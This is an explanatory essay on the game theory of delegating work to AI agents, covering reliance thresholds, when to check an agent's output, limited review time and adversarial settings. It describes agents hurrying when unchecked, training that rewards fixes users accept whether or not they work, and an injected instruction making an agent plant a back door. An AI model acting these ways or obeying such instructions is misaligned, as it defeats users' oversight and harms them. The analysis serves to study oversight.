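# Game theory of human-agent collaboration: gains, losses and the decision to rely

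## What makes working with an agent a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a systematic form in 1944, and economists, biologists and political scientists have since applied it to firms, animals and states. More recently, researchers have applied it to people who work with AI agents, meaning AI systems that give advice or carry out tasks on someone's behalf. A person working with an agent repeatedly decides whether to hand over a task or do it herself, and whether to check the agent's work before accepting or rejecting it. To model these choices as a game, researchers specify who takes part, what each participant can do, what each knows, and how good every outcome is for each of them.

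### An engineer and a coding agent

Suppose a software engineer has to fix a fault in a program. A working fix is worth r = 10 to her, and writing it herself takes effort e = 4, measured in the same arbitrary unit. Assume she always gets it right, which leaves her with 10 − 4 = 6.

She can also delegate the task to a coding agent for a fee of c = 1. If the agent's fix works and she uses it unchecked, she ends with 9. If it fails and nobody notices, she gets none of the 10, the fault does damage of L = 10, and she still pays the fee, so she ends with −11. Her last option is to delegate and then check the result, which lowers her payoff by v = 1. We assume for now that the check catches every error and that she then writes the fix herself. She ends with 8 if the agent's work is right and 10 − 1 − 1 − 4 = 4 if it is wrong.

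These final numbers are her payoffs, with costs and losses already subtracted. Her actions are writing, delegating and checking. A strategy is a complete plan for which action she will take in every situation that might arise, such as "delegate, check anything that touches the payment code, and rewrite whatever fails". Her information is what she knows when she makes each choice. For example, she knows the fee before she delegates, but she does not know whether the fix works until she has checked it.

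### A fixed probability or a responsive player

Suppose that the agent gets faults of this kind right with probability p = 0.9, whatever the engineer does. Writing the fix herself is worth 6. Delegating without a check is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 11 = 7 on average, and delegating with a check is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6, so she should delegate and check. She doesn't need game theory to work this out, because she is the only decision-maker and the agent's reliability is a fixed probability, like the chance of rain. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the individual user's choice the same way. Nature first determines whether the AI is reliable or error-prone, and the user then picks a strategy.

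The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes games from other decisions with a story about a traveller choosing between three bridges. One bridge is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second, and cobras kill 20% on the third. The traveller can study the rocks and the snakes, because their patterns are not hidden from him. The story then adds a pursuer with a gun on the far bank. If the safe bridge is the obvious choice, she will wait there, so perhaps he should risk the rocks, but she can work that out too. The danger at each bridge now depends on where she expects him to cross.

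Whether the coding agent is like the rocks or the pursuer depends on what determines its reliability. If the provider's system spends less computation on users who never check, the engineer can't use the 0.9 she recorded while checking to predict the agent's reliability once she stops. The problem becomes a game when the response to her behavior follows from payoffs on the other side, because she then has to work out what that side stands to gain. Vague instructions also lower an agent's success rate, but she can allow for that without considering anyone else's payoffs.

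### Equilibrium in a small table

In this example, the agent's side gains 3 if its work is accepted and nothing if it is rejected. Careful work reduces its payoff by 2 because of the computation used, and hurried work always fails. The agent's numbers are invented for illustration. Each cell below lists the engineer's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Agent works carefully | Agent hurries |
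|---|---|---|
| Engineer accepts unchecked | 9, 1 | −11, 3 |
| Engineer checks | 8, 1 | 4, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. No single cell here is an equilibrium. If the agent is careful, the engineer does better to skip the check. If she skips it, the agent does better to hurry. If the agent hurries, she does better to check, and if she checks, the agent does better to be careful again.

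The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the engineer checks two times in three, hurrying earns the agent 3 one time in three, an average of 1, the same as careful work. If the agent is careful 15 times in 16, accepting and checking both give the engineer 7.75. Neither can then gain by changing strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that it is disputed whether anyone really randomises, and that the probabilities may instead describe how unsure each player is about the other. An engineer who checks whenever she has fifteen minutes free is not randomising, but her checks may look just as random from the agent's side.

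In the table, each side moves without knowing the other's move. When players move in turn and see earlier moves, the game can be solved by backward induction, which means working out what the last player would do and reasoning back to the first move. Suppose the engineer cannot check the work and the agent's side knows it. Once she delegates, hurrying gives the agent's side 3 and care gives it 1, so the agent hurries and she ends up with −11. She foresees this and writes the fix herself, which gives her 6 and the agent's side 0. If the agent had worked carefully and she had accepted the result, she would have received 9 and the agent's side 1. Economists call a game like this a trust game.

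Small changes in what each side knows can affect the outcome a good deal. If company rules require the engineer to check every fix, and the agent's side knows this before the work begins, it gets 1 if the agent is careful and 0 if the agent hurries. The agent is therefore careful, and the engineer gets 8, slightly more than in the mixed equilibrium. Without the rule, she would be tempted to skip the check because she expected careful work.

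An equilibrium may not predict what players will do, since some games have several. If the engineer and the agent each pick one of two naming conventions and care only that they match, both matching choices are equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one over the other. Hila calls Nash equilibria mathematical solutions with no practical bearing on real situations. That seems too strong for the table above, where the equilibrium at least identifies which habits would undermine themselves, but it is fair to warn against reading 15/16 as a prediction about any actual product.

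### Whether an AI system is a player

The second number in each cell must be a payoff to someone or something. That player gains 3 when hurried work goes undetected, but it is not obvious that a piece of software can gain anything.

The difficulty hardly arises on the most permissive reading of game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that economists who follow Paul Samuelson call anything an agent if its behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function, which is a numerical ranking of outcomes. They count bees, firms and countries as agents, and make no claim about inner states. But a description can fit by accident, as when a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is described as maximising the reduction in flow.

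In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions affected the world differently. A rock fails this test. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy and the mouse slips the wrong way one time in four, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. The mouse counts as an agent because it would go left if it learned that the cheese was now on the left with probability 0.9. A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues apply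 the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by trial and reward. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not, because it no longer changes.

For the engineer, this means that the other player may be the provider's training process. If she stops checking the agent's fixes, the finished model does not change. But if the provider trains the next version on records of which fixes users accepted, that version may be better at producing fixes that users accept, whether or not they work. That game runs over months between the training process and the whole population of users, so one engineer's strategy has little effect on it. Coding agents can also respond to text within a single session. An agent whose work changes when it is told that a reviewer will check every line is adapting to information about consequences, and so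 comes closer to passing the test for being a player on its own. *The Confidence Game* (2026) also provides some evidence that an agent can choose according to an objective. In its experiment, an AI agent's reports maximised the values it had itself stated, though these were not the equilibrium's values.

Another approach assigns the payoffs to people. *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) analyses a driver deciding whether to trust a self-driving car, and lets the car's payoffs stand for those of its owner, manufacturer, designers or insurer. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-cited review, similarly argues that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. On this reading, the 3 in the table is revenue and the 2 is a computing bill, and nobody has to settle what goes on inside the machine. But the company's interests must reach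 the particular task somehow, such as through training, pricing or a cap on computation. If they don't, and the agent pursues no objective that the engineer's conduct could affect, the agent is not a player. Its mistakes then have a fixed probability, and the engineer is in the same position as with the rocks.

Hila objects that classical game theory implicitly assumes every player has the same kind of mind, one with beliefs and desires. Under that assumption, the engineer must predict the agent's action, which depends on what the agent expects of her, which depends on what it thinks she expects, and so on without end. Equilibrium is a way to stop that regress. If the agent has no expectations, there is no regress, and the usual justification for the equilibrium is lost. Hila would therefore treat an AI system's "defection" from the user's aims as a disposition produced by its training and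 settings, rather than as an intention.

The objection is strongest against models in which two minds think about each other. It is weaker against models in which training shapes one side and habit shapes the other until neither changes much, such as Hila's own model of user populations. The objection also has some empirical support, because people apparently do not play against software quite as they play against one another, even when the software behaves identically. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed they were handing it to another operator and others knew it was an automatic controller, but the same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Participants who thought that others saw them as untrustworthy were more willing to delegate to the supposed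 human, but this belief made no difference when participants knew they were delegating to a machine.

### What the engineer does not know

When an agent has a success rate of 0.9, its user can be uncertain in several ways. She may be uncertain about the world, if one fault report in ten is so misleading that no one could fix the fault from it. She may be uncertain about the agent's ability, if it can handle nine kinds of fault out of ten and she does not know which. She may be uncertain about its aims, if nine products in ten put care first and hers could be the tenth. Or she may know its aims exactly and still be uncertain about its next move, because it plays a mixed strategy, choosing its action at random with set probabilities.

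All four give the same expected payoff for a single task but call for different remedies. Better fault reports help in the first case, and keeping the tenth kind of fault for herself helps in the second. She can gradually identify a careless product from its record. If a player mixes its actions, a long record reveals only their frequencies, so she still has to check each new fix. Daronnat's 2021 thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, which is built around a missile-defence video game, likewise separates uncertainty in the agent's reasoning from uncertainty in the environment.

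The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty in games: about what other players will do, what they are thinking, the structure of the game (who is involved, with what actions and payoffs), and moves already made. The engineer faces the last kind when she cannot see whether the agent ran the tests. John Harsanyi argued in 1967–68 that all uncertainty about structure reduces to uncertainty about payoffs. In his method, chance first assigns each player a hidden "type", such as careful or careless, and the players start with the same probabilities for the types. In these terms, a player's reputation is what another player currently believes about their type.

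### Time, attention, money and information

Constraints remove options altogether, rather than lowering their payoffs as costs do. An engineer with ten minutes before a release cannot choose a check that takes an hour, however high its expected payoff. Attention is a similar constraint over a day, since reading one fix carefully leaves less for the next.

Developers' accounts suggest that such limits affect their choices. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 59% of developers said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. Only 9% said that cost and usage limits had no effect on their use. In addition, 51% said they worked alone when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, a benefit that the example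 leaves out. If practice is worth 2 to the engineer, her payoff from writing the fix herself rises from 6 to 8, which is more than she gets from delegating with a check at p = 0.9.

The cost of checking also varies from person to person. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses a model whose terms closely match the symbols used here: a computing cost for delegation, a verification cost, and an error that remains afterwards. In that model, the verification cost is lower for developers with more general ability and no higher for those who know the programming language better. So v = 1 describes one engineer on one task, and a colleague new to the language might face v = 3 for the same fix.

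### Trust, reliance, delegation and adoption

People use "trust" both for what they think of an agent and for what they do with its work. Lee and See use the word only for the attitude, which they define as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose. They call the behaviour reliance, which here means the observable act of letting the agent's action or answer stand. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on intentions and circumstances. Operators who trust a system may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Trust Us* adds perceived risk as a factor that people weigh against their trust before they form an intention.

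The example shows that trust and reliance can diverge. Two engineers both believe that p = 0.9. For the one with v = 1, checking is worth 7.6 and accepting is worth 7, so she checks. For the one with v = 2, checking is worth only 6.6, so she accepts the fix unseen. An observer would probably conclude that the second engineer trusts the agent more, although both trust it equally. Daronnat therefore measured the two separately, asking participants about their trust and timing how long they spent correcting the agent to measure reliance.

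A person can also rely on an agent either by delegating a task before there is any output to see or by adopting an answer after seeing it. The engineer has only the agent's record and the description of the fault when she decides whether to delegate. By the time she decides whether to adopt the agent's fix, she can also examine it, perhaps with an explanation and a statement of confidence. She can sensibly delegate and then decline to adopt the fix, though she still pays the fee.

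For decades, automation researchers and game theorists studied trust with little contact between them. Razin and Feigh attribute the split to the fields' different origins. Research on trust in robots and automation grew out of social psychology, human factors and the study of teams. It treats trust as an attitude with many dimensions, which researchers separate and measure with surveys. Game theorists drew on philosophy, economics and political science. They define a trust problem by its payoffs, usually in a game played once, and try to explain why people trust more often than the payoffs seem to warrant. Researchers studying trust in robots tended to dismiss such games as toys, although their own studies often used simulations followed by a questionnaire.

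In the standard trust game, the trusted player can always do the job, and the only doubt is whether it will. Automation researchers studied incompetence but rarely considered what the machine's side might gain by failing the user. The engineer has to consider both ability and incentives, because she cannot tell from a failed fix whether the agent could not do better or had no reason to.

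## When relying pays: stakes, error costs and limited attention

If an agent succeeds with the same probability p however the engineer treats it, she can ignore its incentives and ask only whether p is high enough. Automation researchers have long compared people with machines this way. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or an automated system should handle a failure-detection task. To apply it, a designer needs to know how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the benefit or harm from each correct or incorrect response. The engineer needs fewer numbers because she never gets a fix wrong and the agent can fail in only one way.

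### The reliance threshold

Suppose first that she can't check the agent's fix, and that a failed fix does no damage beyond the loss of the benefit r. Delegating is then worth rp − c on average, and writing the fix herself is worth r − e. Delegating is better when

p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

The right-hand side is her reliance threshold. With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, it is 0.70. The term e − c is the effort delegation saves her after the fee. If the agent charged 4, delegation would save her nothing, and the agent would have to succeed every time to meet the threshold. *The Confidence Game* uses the same formula for a user deciding how to interpret an agent's report of its own confidence.

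In the running example, an unnoticed failure also causes damage L = 10. A failure now leaves her r + L = 20 worse off than a success, so delegating is worth r − c − (1 − p)(r + L). The threshold for p becomes 1 − (e − c)/(r + L) = 0.85. If the fault were in the payment code and a bad fix caused damage of 90, she would need p above 0.97.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a version of the threshold for people who also make mistakes. In their model, a person sees an AI's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts it or solves the task herself. A correct decision adds 1 to her payoff, a mistake subtracts β, and the effort of solving the task subtracts λ. She solves it correctly with probability a. She should accept when the AI's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). Dividing the engineer's payoffs by 10 gives a = 1, λ = 0.3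 and β = 1, so the threshold is again 0.85. If she got only 95% of her own fixes right, the threshold would fall to 0.80, and it would make sense for her to rely on an agent that fails 20% of the time even though she fails only 5% of the time.

Improvements in the agent don't help her if it stays below the threshold. If she can't check its work, she writes every fix herself whether p is 0.6 or 0.8. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the expected payoff of person and AI together, which often meant giving up some accuracy on cases that the person would solve anyway. Expected payoffs rose on most of their datasets. The gain often disappeared when they scored actual decisions as right or wrong instead, so the argument is better supported than the training method.

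*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) treats the same inequality as a source of overreliance. A person may follow an AI she knows is less accurate than she is, because overriding it takes more effort than the extra accuracy is worth. If we judge by expected payoff instead, overreliance means relying when another choice had a higher expected payoff, and underreliance means not relying when relying had the highest. By that standard, the engineer who can't check and accepts a fix at p = 0.9 is not overrelying, since she gets 7 on average instead of 6. Her employer may prefer Holstein and colleagues' definition, because the employer doesn't bear her effort.

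They propose paying a bonus for correct answers that people work out alone. In their experiment, 180 participants had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images and could see an AI's suggestions and confidence. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus that applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the final decisions, while the flat bonus led participants to chase the extra money at the expense of performance. People therefore seem to weigh effort when they decide whether to rely, but paying them for effort on every task is a poor way to correct for this.

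The inequality also gives the largest error cost at which relying is still worthwhile. At p = 0.9, accepting an unchecked fix is better than writing one as long as L is below 20. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does a similar calculation for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task just outside what GPT-4 did well. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so relying on GPT-4 is worthwhile only if someone can catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

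### Writing, checking or accepting

Now give the engineer back her perfect check, at v = 1.

| Choice | Expected payoff | In the example | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the fix herself | r − e | 6 | p is below 0.50 |
| Delegate and check | r − c − v − (1 − p)e | 4 + 4p | p is between 0.50 and 0.9375 |
| Delegate and accept unchecked | r − c − (1 − p)(r + L) | 20p − 11 | p is above 0.9375 |

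Checking beats writing when the fee and the check together are less than the writing effort she expects to avoid, so c + v < pe, or p > (c + v)/e = 0.50. Catching a failed fix saves her r + L but requires e for the repair, a net gain of r − e + L = 16. A fix fails with probability 1 − p, so accepting beats checking when v > (1 − p)(r − e + L), or p > 1 − v/(r − e + L) = 0.9375, the same 15/16 as in the mixed equilibrium. The old threshold of 0.85 between writing and accepting no longer matters, because at that point each is worth 6 and checking is worth 7.4.

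Higher stakes make her check more but don't change how much she delegates, because the damage L appears only in the upper threshold. If L rises from 10 to 90, she keeps checking until p reaches about 0.99, but she still starts delegating at 0.50 because her checks catch every failure.

Checking a draft can take about a quarter as long as doing the task, close to the example's ratio of 1 to 4. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft, if their grading time is a fair proxy for review time. Lijo reports that GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per draft. Counting only time, checking therefore beats working alone when more than 28% of drafts are good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If only those drafts are usable and the expert redoes the rest from scratch, the work goes 1.12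 times as fast as without the model.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that the same three regions appear under much more general assumptions, with workers who differ in how fast they work and how well they spot errors. The worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so mixing delegation with working alone never beats the better of the two, and she switches abruptly between them. At p = 0.9, the engineer switches from checking to accepting at v = 1.6. An engineer with v = 1.55 checks everything, averages 7.05 and releases no faulty fixes, while a colleague with v = 1.65 checks nothing, averages 7.00 and releases one faulty fix in ten.

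Some experimental evidence suggests that people weigh effort against risk in this way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who propose that people choose to over-rely on an AI when the effort of working through its explanation outweighs the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Earlier researchers had attributed over-reliance to cognitive biases triggered by the mere presence of an explanation.

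### Choosing without a probability

The engineer may have no idea what p is on her first day with a new agent. *Challenges of human–machine collaboration in risky decision-making* (Xiong, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes expected utility as the standard for choices whose probabilities are knowable. Without an estimate of p, she has to decide from the payoffs alone.

| | Agent's fix works | Agent's fix fails |
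|---|---|---|
| Write it herself | 6 | 6 |
| Delegate and check | 8 | 4 |
| Delegate and accept | 9 | −11 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 6, 4 and −11, so she writes the fix herself. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an action's payoff falls short of the best one possible for the outcome that occurs. If the fix works, the best payoff is 9 and the regrets are 3, 1 and 0. If it fails, the best payoff is 6 and the regrets are 0, 2 and 17. The largest regrets for the three actions are 3, 2 and 17, so she checks.

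An engineer who follows maximin acts as if the fix were bound to fail. That makes sense for the traveller whose pursuer wants him to pick the wrong bridge, but no one is choosing fault reports to mislead the engineer. Minimax regret is less pessimistic, but it requires her to believe that what matters is how far she falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and that a shortfall of 2 is equally bad whether the fix works or fails. It also makes her choice depend on options she would never take. If her company forbids unchecked acceptance, the best payoff after a success drops from 9 to 8. Writing and checking then each have a largest regret of 2, so the rule no longer favours checking, even though neither action's payoffs have changed.

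The more serious objection is that both rules ignore evidence. If the agent's first hundred fixes all work, the six numbers in the table stay the same, and an engineer who follows maximin still writes the next fix herself. An engineer who maximises expected payoff would have changed her choice long before. If she starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, her estimate after k successes and no failures is (k + 1)/(k + 2). Fifteen successful checks bring it to 16/17, just above the threshold of 0.9375, so checking the sixteenth fix is no longer worthwhile for that fix alone. Lijo proposes a stricter standard, under which a person stops checking only once she is 95% confident that the error rate is low enough. The number of consecutive successful checks this requires is roughly three divided by the acceptable error rate. For the engineer's rate of 1/16, it is 47.

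A defender of worst-case reasoning can reply that she should apply it only to the values of p that her evidence leaves open. If the agent's record persuades her that p lies between 0.80 and 0.97, the lowest expected payoffs are 6 for writing, 7.2 for checking and 5 for accepting, so checking is now the maximin choice. This seems a reasonable compromise, but she has to decide how wide to make the range, and she never gets a record to base it on if she writes every fix herself. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise machines may never find out whether the machine is better, partly because they explore too little.

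### A limited number of checks

Suppose the engineer has five faults to deal with this morning but time for only two checks. The agent handles some of these faults better than others.

| Agent's success probability | Best payoff without a check | Payoff with a check | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 (write) | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 6 (write) | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.85 | 6 (write or accept) | 7.4 | 1.4 |
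| 0.90 | 7 (accept) | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 8 (accept) | 7.8 | −0.2 |

She should check the fixes at 0.80 and 0.85. The one at 0.60 is the most likely to fail, but checking it gains her little because she can write that fix herself at almost no loss. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a reviewer with a limited budget should consider the impact of an error, what she could do about it and the cost of review, as well as the error's likelihood. When reviewers could look at 20% of outputs in its benchmark, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as this broader ranking on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The broader ranking did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can act on.

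If she spends one of her two checks on the fault at 0.90, she gains 0.6 but forgoes the 1.2 that the check would have gained elsewhere. Economists call the payoff lost by using up one unit of a limited resource its shadow price. Adding any shadow price between 0.6 and 1.2 to v leads her to check the same two faults. At a price of 1, a check effectively costs 2, and the formulas give a checking range of 0.75 to 0.875 instead of 0.50 to 0.9375. At a price of 1.4, the most a check can gain her, both thresholds reach 0.85 and the range vanishes, so she again chooses only between writing and accepting unseen.

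So when checks are scarce, an engineer should write more fixes herself and also accept more of the agent's fixes unread, even though her beliefs about the agent have not changed. For faults with p between 0.50 and 0.75, she writes fixes that she would have delegated and checked on a quiet day. For faults with p between 0.875 and 0.9375, she accepts fixes that she would otherwise have read.

If the engineer is short of time for all her work, and not just for reviewing, she does less of the work herself instead of more. Huang and colleagues limit the total time a worker can spend on doing and verifying tasks, and find that some workers who would otherwise avoid AI delegate without checking, because they don't have time to do the job themselves. In the example, suppose that every unit of effort counts double for her, so that e = 8 and v = 2. She then writes only when p is below 0.375, and accepts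 the work unseen once p reaches about 0.83.

The shadow price rises as agents produce more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the time needed to review every output properly with the time reviewers have. When they don't have enough, reviewers either skip some outputs or read each one less thoroughly, and in both cases they catch a smaller share of errors. Hiring and better tools add capacity, but more slowly than AI-assisted output can grow. A single shadow price per check may also be too simple when tasks have to queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one human, and finds that each answer delays the other waiting tasks and that adding a task can reverse the order in which the human should answer two others.

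In rational inattention, a more general theory of scarce attention, a person chooses how much to learn before she acts. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, trace the theory to the economist Christopher Sims. In the usual version, the cost of information is proportional to how much it reduces her uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Matějka and McKay showed that people who face such costs choose according to a logit formula, so they are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. The engineer's check instead has a fixed cost of 1, whether she is almost sure of the fix or has no idea.

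Chen and colleagues study free AI advice given to a person who can then pay to learn more before deciding. They prove that the advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision if only two states of the world are possible, such as a fix that works and a fix that fails, but they show that it can when there are three. In their example, a treatment helps mild cases a little and severe cases a lot but harms a third group of patients. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip tests that she would otherwise have ordered and that would have led to better treatment. Their measure of quality leaves out the cost of the tests, so the doctor may still be better off once she counts what she saves by skipping them.

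Their guarantee for two states depends on how they price information. If each check has a fixed price, free advice can do harm even in the engineer's problem. Suppose p averages 0.93, so she checks every fix and averages 7.72. The provider then sends a free note that sorts the fixes into two equal groups, with p = 0.92 and p = 0.94. She checks the first group and accepts the second without checking. Her average rises to 7.74, but 3% of all fixes now fail unnoticed, where none did before.

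### Checks that miss errors

Real checks miss some failed fixes. If the engineer's check catches a share s of them, each failure lowers her payoff by e when she catches it and by r + L when she doesn't. With s = 0.8, the average loss per failure rises from 4 to 7.2, and checking is worth 8 − 7.2(1 − p). Checking now beats writing the fix herself only above p = 0.72, and accepting without a check is better still above 0.92. If she also wrongly rejects one working fix in ten and rewrites it unnecessarily, the range where checking is best shrinks further, to between 0.76 and 0.89. A check that catches fewer than 5 failures in 12 is never the best option, even if it raises no false alarms.

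Higher stakes can also lead the engineer to write the fix herself if her check is imperfect. At p = 0.9 and with a perfect check, she never does so, however large L becomes. With s = 0.8, she accepts the fix unseen when L is below 6.5, checks it when L is between 6.5 and 74, and writes her own when L is above 74, because the errors that slip through would do too much damage. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that can verify a premise before acting on it. The agent should act without verifying when little is at stake. When a great deal is at stake, it should not act at all, because even a successful check leaves too much doubt. Verification is worthwhile only in between, and only if it takes little enough effort.

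Huang and colleagues show how to estimate s from real chest X-ray diagnoses. They count a diagnosis as a success if it matches expert opinion on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, one clinician succeeded on 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone succeeded on 36.8%. Using the AI also cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. In their model, these figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, far too few to make checking worthwhile in the engineer's example. But the gap between 39.5% and 36.8% is a single case, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of the method rather than a test of the model.

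A reviewer can also choose how long to check. In Lijo's model, each further minute of checking has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. She should stop once the probability of an undiscovered error falls to the average time it takes to find one, divided by the time saved by catching it. If an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and letting it through loses 600, that probability is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. She would spend about 12 minutes on a draft from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 on one from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts would go out with an error. A better agent therefore saves her time but doesn't make her finished work more accurate, until it is so good that she no longer checks at all.

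In this model, a reviewer loses more by underestimating the agent's error rate than by overestimating it. If an agent is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the damage from the errors she lets through. One who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested parts of this on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs that might contain one wrong figure, and its prompt set the costs so that checking every line was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When the prompt gave the true error rate, three reviews in four checked nothing at 2%, just over half checked every line at 5%, and all of them did from 10% upwards. Almost none stopped partway, so the reviewer behaved more like the engineer with her fixed-price check than like someone deciding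 how long to look. When the prompt put the error rate at 3% and it was really 30%, 29 of 40 reviews checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the prompt gave the true rate. Unlike the reviewer, people deciding whether to read a fix before lunch don't have the costs written out for them.

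## Shared, mixed and opposed interests

An engineer can use the reliance threshold to work out how often her agent must succeed, but not to predict how often it will. If the success rate depends on what the agent's side stands to gain, she has to compare that side's payoffs with her own. The two sets of payoffs can be identical, directly opposed or partly aligned, and a habit that works well when interests are shared can do serious harm when they are opposed.

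### Shared payoffs and the stag hunt

If the provider trained its agent so that the agent's payoff always equalled the engineer's, the two would be playing what game theorists call a common-payoff game. In the earlier game of careful and hurried work, careful work would then give the agent 9 and hurried work −11 if the engineer accepted its fix unchecked. If she checked the fix, careful work would give the agent 8 and hurried work 4. The agent would work carefully whatever she did, so she could stop checking.

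Players with a common payoff can still fail to coordinate. Suppose a repair needs a code change and a new test, and the engineer and the agent each pick a job without seeing the other's choice. Both get 8 if she writes the code and the agent writes the test, 4 if they swap jobs, and 0 if they pick the same job. Both divisions of the work are Nash equilibria, because a player who switches alone duplicates the other's work. She should write the code unless she thinks the agent is more than 2/3 likely to write it. The agent could avoid the problem by telling her which job it has picked, and she could believe it, since the agent's side gains nothing by misleading her.

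The stag hunt adds a safe option that doesn't depend on the other players. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Similarly, the engineer could start writing detailed specifications and the provider could adapt its agent to use them, but either effort is wasted without the other.

| | Agent's side cooperates | Agent's side plays safe |
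|---|---|---|
| Engineer cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Engineer plays safe | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the agent's side cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 4q to the person and playing safe is worth 3, so she should cooperate only if q is above 0.75. Both players cooperating is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. Neither can gain by exploiting a partner who cooperates, so only doubt keeps them from the better outcome. The doubt can be about beliefs as well as actions. Suppose she is 80% sure that the agent's side expects her to cooperate. If it does, it will cooperate with probability 0.9, and if it doesn't, it won't cooperate. Her q is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so she plays safe, although the agent's side would very probably have cooperated if it had been sure that she would.

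If the agent behaves the same way whatever its side expects, 0.75 is just a reliance threshold that she can compare with the agent's record. A good fallback makes cooperation harder in either case. If playing safe were worth only 1, she would cooperate at any q above 0.25.

### Zero-sum play

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. An engineer and the provider of an ordinary coding agent are not playing such a game, since she would never hire the agent if she lost whatever the provider gained. But suppose an attacker hides instructions in a file the agent reads, and they make the agent put a back door in one of two modules. The engineer has time to review only one module. Her payoffs are below, and the attacker's are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

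| | Back door in payments | Back door in logging |
|---|---|---|
| She reviews payments | 0 | −5 |
| She reviews logging | −10 | 0 |

If she always reviews payments, an attacker who knows this puts the back door in the logging module and she loses 5. If she reviews payments at random two times in three, she loses 10/3 on average wherever the back door is. The attacker can make sure that she loses at least that much on average by choosing payments at random one time in three. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, the lowest limit one player can put on their average loss equals the highest average loss the other can force. This is the minimax theorem, and the strategies that achieve these guarantees are the game's minimax solution.

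She doesn't need to guess what the attacker believes. She can even publish her probabilities, as long as she keeps each day's choice secret. Worst-case reasoning is easier to defend here than it was with the fault reports, which nobody was choosing to mislead her, because the attacker is choosing against her.

The minimax strategy loses her more than necessary when her partner is merely careless. If the flaw is an honest mistake and falls in the payment module 90% of the time, she loses 0.5 on average by reviewing payments every time, but still loses 3.33 with the minimax strategy.

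### The trust game

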